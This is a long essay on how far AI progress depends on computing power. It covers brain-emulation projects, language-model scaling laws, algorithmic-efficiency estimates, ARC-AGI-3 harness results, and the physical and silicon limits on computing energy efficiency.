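The first was the Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. Its closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, describes software that assembles models of mouse brain tissue semi-automatically and infers whatever nobody has measured. The models contain average information about neurons and their connections, so they do not reproduce any particular mouse, and they are simpler for the less-studied regions. The project's website makes a larger claim, crediting it with all the main algorithms needed for "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain".

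Averaging presumably removes whatever an individual mouse has learned. That would matter less to someone who, like Kurzweil, wanted only the brain's general design. But a model built from that design would have to learn for itself, and the statement lists no model that learned to behave like a mouse.

The second attempt was the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2014 he and two other directors cut much of the research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The next year the board replaced the three directors with a larger group. When the project ended in 2023, it had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and had not simulated a whole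 human brain.

The Human Brain Project produced an atlas of about 200 brain structures, a map of one part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons, and shared research tools called EBRAINS. A clinical trial with 356 patients tested whether personalised brain models could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) is favourable and credits the project with a new paradigm of digital neuroscience. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less positive and said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

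A lack of data to put into the models has been a more basic obstacle to whole brain simulation than a lack of computing power. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe trial runs on large GPU clusters that approached the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. They found that memory and the connections between chips now limit such simulations more than processing speed does. *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* (2019) had already identified the shortage of measurements for setting the models' parameters, along with the lack of a clear hypothesis for the simulations to test.

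### Why nobody can simulate a worm

The worm *C. elegans* is a better test of this diagnosis than the human brain, because so much about the human brain is unknown at once. The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 direct electrical connections.

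Simulating the 302 neurons of the roundworm C. elegans would take very little computing power by current standards. Bostrom reported an estimate that simulating a human brain in Blue Brain's detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 2 × 10⁸ for each of 100 billion neurons. At that rate, 302 neurons would need 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. One NVIDIA B300 accelerator can do 75,000 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

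People have been trying to simulate the nematode's brain since the 1990s. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk by a researcher in the field, describes their attempts. In 2004 a Japanese team published a model that reacted to a virtual poke on the head. The team did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was starting a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up in 2012, and the problem is still open.

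The most complete recent model reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but the model's brain contains only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but often not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded what the others did. This covered 23,433 pairs, two thirds of those possible in the head, and 1,310 of them passed a strict test for a reliable response.

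The group then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, though, R² was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have done better. Adjusting the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

The measurements differed from the wiring partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack one of the main mechanisms for this, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better. Some of these signals took effect in under a second, so a simulation cannot treat them as a slow background influence. The worms were held still and less active than normal ones, so a crawling worm may behave differently.

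This looks like an example of Allen's complexity brake, because better instruments revealed a second signalling system in the worm on top of the one biologists had spent fifteen years mapping. But the instruments have also improved a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of tracing one neuron's connections at $16,500 for the original worm map and around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing 100 billion human neurons would still cost $10 trillion. No one has recorded more than 90% of the worm's neurons at once. The group also estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress partly reflects how little effort has gone into it.

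The Asterisk essay argues that a model of the worm is now within reach, using faster microscopes, data from thousands of animals and machine learning to infer the missing parameters. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes a similar programme of disturbing one neuron, measuring the effect on another, and repeating this for the whole network. The programme is plausible and consists almost entirely of laboratory work.

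Using more computing power to fit a model to behaviour cannot make up for the missing measurements either. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but researchers could learn nothing about worms or flies from it, because the trained network could compensate for the wrong animal's brain. A simulated worm that crawls realistically is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a worm's brain.

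### The case for computing power

AI advanced by the third route on Allen's list, training networks on examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Programs had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories and could make five guesses. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

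The main ideas were more than twenty years old. The Toronto group added scale and a few changes that made large networks easier to train. They trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for computer games. Each card could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second, so the pair could do no more than 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in six days. Blue Gene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could have done that many in just over three hours.

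The hardware for this result existed seven years earlier, in one of the most expensive machines in the world, but nobody used it that way. ImageNet did not exist until 2009, and few researchers expected a large neural network to win. This fits Moravec's view that AI advances with the machines ordinary researchers can afford, since a week on two gaming graphics cards costs almost nothing and researchers can try again after a failure. The seven-year delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence appears once computing power reaches a threshold.

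Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a general rule from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing, chiefly search and learning, eventually do better. He gave the falling cost of computation as the underlying reason.

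Sutton's rule is about which methods win as computing gets cheaper. It does not imply that any method will work on a big enough computer, and researchers still have to find the general method. Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had put a lot of knowledge into the successful networks too. AlexNet, for instance, looks for the same patterns in every part of an image because its designers knew that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton and Brooks are both right about AlexNet, because its designers built in one very general fact about images and left the rest to training.

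### What ten times more compute buys

For language models, the benefit of more compute can be put into numbers. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a scaling law:

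L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, one from the model's limited size and one from its limited data.

The constants first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the curve. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. The published constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. The corrected formula agrees with 20:

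L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To spend ten times more in the best way, a developer would make the model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3.1 times as much data. Both reducible terms then shrink by the same factor:

10^(−ab/(a+b)) = 10^(−0.178) = 0.66

Ten times more compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.921. Chinchilla's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute would reduce that number to 6.8, and the formula's minimum is 6.2.

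The constants are still uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller training runs and gets a higher floor and a steeper data exponent. The last two columns below are calculated from each set of constants.

| Fit | Floor E | Reducible loss removed by 10 times more compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's original, 2022 | 1.69 | 30% | 88 times |
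| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 34% | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026 | 1.91 | 37% | 33 times |

On the middle row, a company with a fixed budget would wait more than nine years to halve its reducible loss if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, halving it takes less than two and a half years. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that cheaper chips alone would have improved language models slowly, so their improvement since 2020 has depended on spending.

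A small fall in loss may still matter a lot. Any decent model can predict most tokens easily, so the remaining improvement is concentrated in the hard ones, which can include the next step of a proof or the name of the murderer in a detective story. But the formula gives only the average loss, so it does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do. It also assumes that the training method and the kind of data stay the same.

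### Measuring progress in algorithms

Methods also improved. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

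Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give Ho's result as a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about 10-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms would account for 38% of the combined growth and more compute for the rest. Other estimates from 2025 are lower. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high, because the more efficient models were also trained with more compute. Their own reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold per year.

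The researchers tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small language model, swapped out the past decade's improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements fix the same problem. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

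Most of the missing factor seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. It was replaced by the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage directly with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the compute used for notable models in 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much as the first transformers.

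The second such change came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that developers should use more data and smaller models than Kaplan had recommended. The two recipes barely differ for small models, but at 2023 scale the newer one reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's size. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so some of the gap may be due to lack of practice, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Ho and colleagues had checked for methods that improve with scale and judged the effect negligible. But their data could easily have hidden it, because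 the later published models they compared were mostly also the larger ones, so an advantage that grows with scale would look like one that grows with time. Even a small controlled experiment is better evidence on this point.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much computation is used in training and which older method is the baseline. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years under Moore's law. A recent type of transformer gains 63% a year compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two however large the models get.

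They did not test changes to the training data, which may have been a mistake. They cite a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, who claim in its title that progress in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, comes mostly from data.

### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs does grow with scale, no percentage split of the credit between its inventors and the buyers of bigger computers is correct. The gain would have stayed small without those computers, and the buyers would have missed it if they had used LSTMs.

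*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithms (A) are at 100 and compute (T) is at 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the existing ones fully. Ten times more compute raises capability to 100 × 100 = 10,000, a hundredfold gain. Someone using the usual formula, A × T, would attribute a factor of ten in that gain to better algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed.

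Compute also affects which methods people discover. A method that helps only in large models looks unremarkable in a small experiment, and might even look harmful, so a laboratory without large computers would probably drop it. Small experiments can also make a flawed method look right. Kaplan's recipe came partly from models too small to show the right balance between model size and data, and correcting it took hundreds of larger training runs.

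But researchers may also have found methods suited to large scale because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found better methods for small models instead. The record can't settle this, since it contains no decade without growth in compute. The question matters for forecasts because a halt in computing growth would redirect progress in algorithms if this explanation is right, but would stop much of that progress if it depends on growing compute.

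### Two recent tests

Reasoning models are a case where a new method changed what computing power could achieve. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Developers start with an ordinary language model and have it write out long chains of intermediate steps for problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. They then use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

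Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the step to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. The models also use much more compute to answer each question. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with longer thinking, so the new method provided another way to improve results by adding compute. This is very close to what Sutton described. A forecast made in 2023 by extrapolating only the pretraining curve would have missed the largest improvement of the following year.

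The second case is the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from earlier in 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September.

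The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed conversations that grew too long for the model's memory.

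| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at full effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses. On the games solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens. A change in how a finished model keeps track of its own work therefore produced a 37-point gain with less compute. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports.

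However, TNW's headline goes too far. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The harness doesn't explain that eightfold gain, so Astra was a much better model. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much from better training.

### Which weaknesses remain

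Several researchers have argued that scale will not be enough. Yann LeCun, who developed the kind of image network that AlexNet enlarged, holds that models trained to predict text lack a proper model of the world and cannot plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needs too much data and cannot be trusted to work outside its training examples. He wants systems that also manipulate explicit symbols. Sutskever, of the AlexNet team, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models still generalise far worse than people do.

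LeCun's mathematical argument about reliability assumes that errors are final. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and one error spoils the answer, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Longer tasks would then be hopeless. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is false for a model that can notice a mistake and go back. With the Provider Adapter, Astra nearly always finished ARC-AGI-3 games, some of which run to hundreds of frames.

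That refutes the argument that long tasks are impossible in principle, but it does not show that models are reliable. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the games have a definite end, so a player finds out quickly whether a plan worked. ARC Prize notes that the real world is not like this, and it does not call Astra a general intelligence. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored lower with a little reasoning than with none, which is another reason to doubt its reliability.

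The sceptics' case on learning from few examples has weakened. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and used their median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also wrote compact rules for how each game worked, in its own notation. Marcus could fairly say that these rules are the explicit symbols he has been asking for, and LeCun's critics could fairly say that they amount to a model of a small world. Nobody programmed the notation in, which supports Sutton's position.

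Sceptics reply that Astra had already trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so it needs little experience only if that training is left out of the count. They are right about the total, and the difference is serious for understanding how people learn. But the amount of new experience matters more to someone who wants a system that can handle an unfamiliar task. Astra was not economical with money or energy. Its best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by ARC Prize's human testers, whose brains used energy worth less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices.

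Of language models' weaknesses, learning after deployment has changed least. A person gets better at a job over six months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and what it works out in one conversation is lost in the next unless software saves it. Developers have responded with longer memories, files of notes and frequent retraining. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows both how much such software can help and how badly the model does when it has to select what to store. ARC Prize's testers got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so even a perfect score covers only what a player can learn in about ten minutes.

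## How much improvement physics still allows, as calculated from 2000 to 2026

AI's progress has depended heavily on growing computing power, so a forecast needs some idea of how much further that growth can go. Physicists have calculated limits that hold for any computer, and engineers have calculated much tighter ones for silicon chips. The silicon limits matter more to a forecaster, because chips would reach them within decades at recent rates of progress.

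### A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer weighing one kilogram could possibly run. Each operation has to move some part of the machine into a distinguishably different state. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that, which is shorter the more energy the part has. For a computer with total energy E, this gives

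operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all of the computer's mass served as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components does not help, because each one then runs more slowly.

Such a machine would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with an error rate of one in ten billion, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. He also considered a less extreme version that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter and would do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

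Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would need 250 years to reach the upper limit, and thought it highly unlikely to last that long. The physicist Lev Levitin, who had helped derive the speed limit that Lloyd used, later estimated 75 to 80 years to reach a quantum limit, according to Live Science's *Computers Faster Only for 75 More Years*. Both limits would be reached well after the dates forecast for machine intelligence. Kurzweil's fitted curve reaches about 10³¹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2059, the last date he listed, which is still only a billionth of the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter. The curve would pass Lloyd's upper limit only around 2090. Limits this remote do not help determine whether growth will stop in 2030 or in 2060.

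Miniaturisation has also slowed while transistors are still far larger than atoms. Lloyd noted that two more decades of exponential improvement would produce computers that process information on individual atoms. Two decades later, NVIDIA's H100 had one transistor for every 10,000 square nanometres of chip, an area that holds about 70,000 silicon atoms in a single layer.

### The most efficient possible silicon chip

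Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, used the parts of a real chip to estimate the most operations it could ever do with one joule of energy. They counted 4-bit operations because they wanted an upper bound and operations on short numbers use the least energy. They modeled a digital chip with separate memory and logic and no nanotubes or other engineered nanomaterials. Each time a transistor or wire switches, it loses nearly all its stored energy as heat.

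The calculation begins with the transistors:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches per operation

An energy barrier no higher than the Landauer limit would be useless, because random heat would carry a bit across it about half the time. The risk falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A chip with 80 billion transistors switching two billion times a second has 1.6 × 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. By a simple estimate, keeping errors below one a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, based on earlier studies.

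Today's transistors still use energies far above that range. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of the best current transistors uses 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch. They put the minimum for reliable switching at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly a hundredth as much.

Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It has 16 AND gates, one for each pairing of a bit from the first number with a bit from the second, and 12 adders that combine the results. The circuit takes 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for a better layout. Typically only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each cycle, so their minimum is about 30 switches. Their maximum of 3,000 assumes that nearly every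 transistor switches and that control logic multiplies the total by ten, which is roughly the overhead they found in the H100.

Each switch also has to charge a wire:

wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, and those in the H100 are on average about five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates. A transistor can in theory work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, too small a difference for reliable logic. Ho and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

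The midpoints below are geometric means of their ranges.

| Input | Best case | Worst case | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

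At the midpoints of the ranges, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because a random draw often puts one of the two energies well above its midpoint, and the larger energy makes up most of the total.

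Leakage turned out to be small. Eighty billion of the older flat transistors would leak 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget, but the same number of fin-shaped transistors would leak only about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out, though they noted that it matters again at very low voltages. A circuit at 0.1 volts switches slowly and leaks for longer during each operation, so the best case in the table is probably too optimistic.

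The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the ceiling could easily be 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

### How far today's chips are from the ceiling

Ho and colleagues concluded that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, which does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Their ceiling was for 4-bit operations, which the H100 doesn't support, so they converted it to 16 bits. They divided by 16 because a multiplier for numbers four times as long is about 16 times as large. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure.

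NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, and its successor, Rubin, have 4-bit arithmetic. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives the power of a complete data centre (100 megawatts for 40,000 GPUs) instead of one chip. The table repeats the comparison for each number format and leaves out the higher speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

| Processor | Format | Operations per joule | Ceiling | Possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
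| H100, 2022 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 times |
| H100, 2022 | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 410 times |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 8-bit | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 330 times |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 4-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 440 times |
| Rubin, 2026, whole data centre | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180 times |
| Rubin, 2026, whole data centre | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340 times |

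The gap is wider at 4 bits because the conversion assumes that halving the bits quadruples a chip's speed, while on real chips it usually only doubles it. The choice of format therefore changes the gap by about a factor of two, which is well within the uncertainty of the ceiling.

At 8 bits, Blackwell Ultra is only 25% more efficient than the H100, although it came out three years later. Most of its advantage comes from using 4-bit arithmetic, which is already factored into the ceiling.

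Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement takes

2.7 × log₂(207) ≈ 21 years

which puts the end of the trend in about 2044. Starting from Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit figure, it takes almost 24 years and ends around 2049. One standard deviation in the ceiling moves either date by about six years. Progress would probably slow down well before the ceiling, since designers would have to get every input close to its best value at once.

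This limit constrains some forecasts. Kurzweil expected that by about 2049, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to ten billion human brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second by his estimate of the brain's capacity. Even if CMOS chips reached the central estimate of their maximum energy efficiency, a computer that fast would draw 43 gigawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost over $4 million an hour.

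Physical limits leave more room for more modest forecasts of price-performance, because electricity is still a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if energy efficiency had stopped improving then, cheaper chips could have cut the total cost by up to a factor of eleven.

### Whether silicon could match the brain's efficiency

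The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Its efficiency in operations per joule also depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody has measured. The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. One, based on modeling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

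A third method uses the heat released by erasing bits to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each necessary operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive.

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task would need more than 10²¹. The table converts these figures into power, assuming every operation is 4-bit.

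| Operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | Power on Blackwell Ultra | Power at the CMOS ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 W | 0.002 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 93 W | 0.2 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 kW | 21 W |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 93 MW | 210 kW |

Silicon's limit therefore does not rule out brain-like efficiency, at least for arithmetic. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a 2025 chip's efficiency is within a factor of five of the brain's, and silicon's limit is about a hundred times better than the brain. The brain matches that limit only at the top of his main range. If the work needs 16-bit numbers, a chip at the limit uses 16 times as much power, but still less than 4 watts for 10¹⁵ operations per second.

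Some researchers think the brain does far more. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses an estimate of 10²¹ operations per second by Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, who concluded that matching the brain was out of reach this century. The reply treats the question as open. Dettmers may be right about the brain, but his conclusion about hardware now looks wrong, because the 100-megawatt data centre in NVIDIA's specification does 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. If his estimate is correct, though, no chip covered by the CMOS calculation could match the brain on 20 watts.

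A bigger problem for silicon is memory. Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, and they give about 5 picojoules as the cost of fetching one bit from a current memory chip. Suppose a program does 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs a new 4-bit number from memory for each one. The fetching alone takes

10¹⁵ × 4 × 5 × 10⁻¹² J = 20,000 watts

compared with 93 watts for the arithmetic. AI companies reduce this cost by using each number for many customers' requests at once, but a robot with a single brain could not do that.

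*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns against predicting the energy use of real programs from peak efficiency, since moving data takes most of the energy. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) identifies the connections within and between chips as the main source of wasted energy. Communication also takes more power than computation in the brain's grey matter, about 35 times as much according to an estimate cited by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

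### What the industry plans to build

Chip makers have a fairly detailed plan for the next ten years. The dates for the last two rows come from a roadmap that imec presented in 2022, and dates that far ahead usually slip.

| Change | Purpose | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Better control of the channel, so less leakage | Samsung in 2022, Intel and TSMC in 2025 |
| Power from the back of the chip | Less voltage lost on the way, more room for signal wires in front | Intel in 2025, TSMC planned for late 2026 |
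| Stacked transistors | An n-type and a p-type transistor in the area of one | About 2032 |
| Two-dimensional channels | Shorter gates | About 2036 |

Ordinary shrinking contributes little to this plan. Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which projects that the spacing between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank as much, density would rise 1.6-fold, whereas doubling every two years for fifteen years would raise it about 180-fold.

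The same roadmap keeps the voltage at 0.6 volts, which limits the gain in efficiency. At that voltage, with the roadmap's gate spacing, today's switching energy and 300 switches per operation, a chip would do about 6 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, six times as many as Blackwell Ultra. Cutting the switches to 30 per operation would make that nearly 60 times as many, but would leave almost no control logic. Most of the 200-fold improvement therefore depends on much lower voltages, which are not in the roadmap, or on designs simpler than anyone has built.

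Mamaluy and colleagues cite the US Department of Energy's goal of a 100-fold gain in efficiency within a decade and a 1,000-fold gain within two. Doubling every 2.7 years gives only a 13-fold gain in a decade. A 1,000-fold gain would also exceed the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, so it would probably require a different kind of computing.

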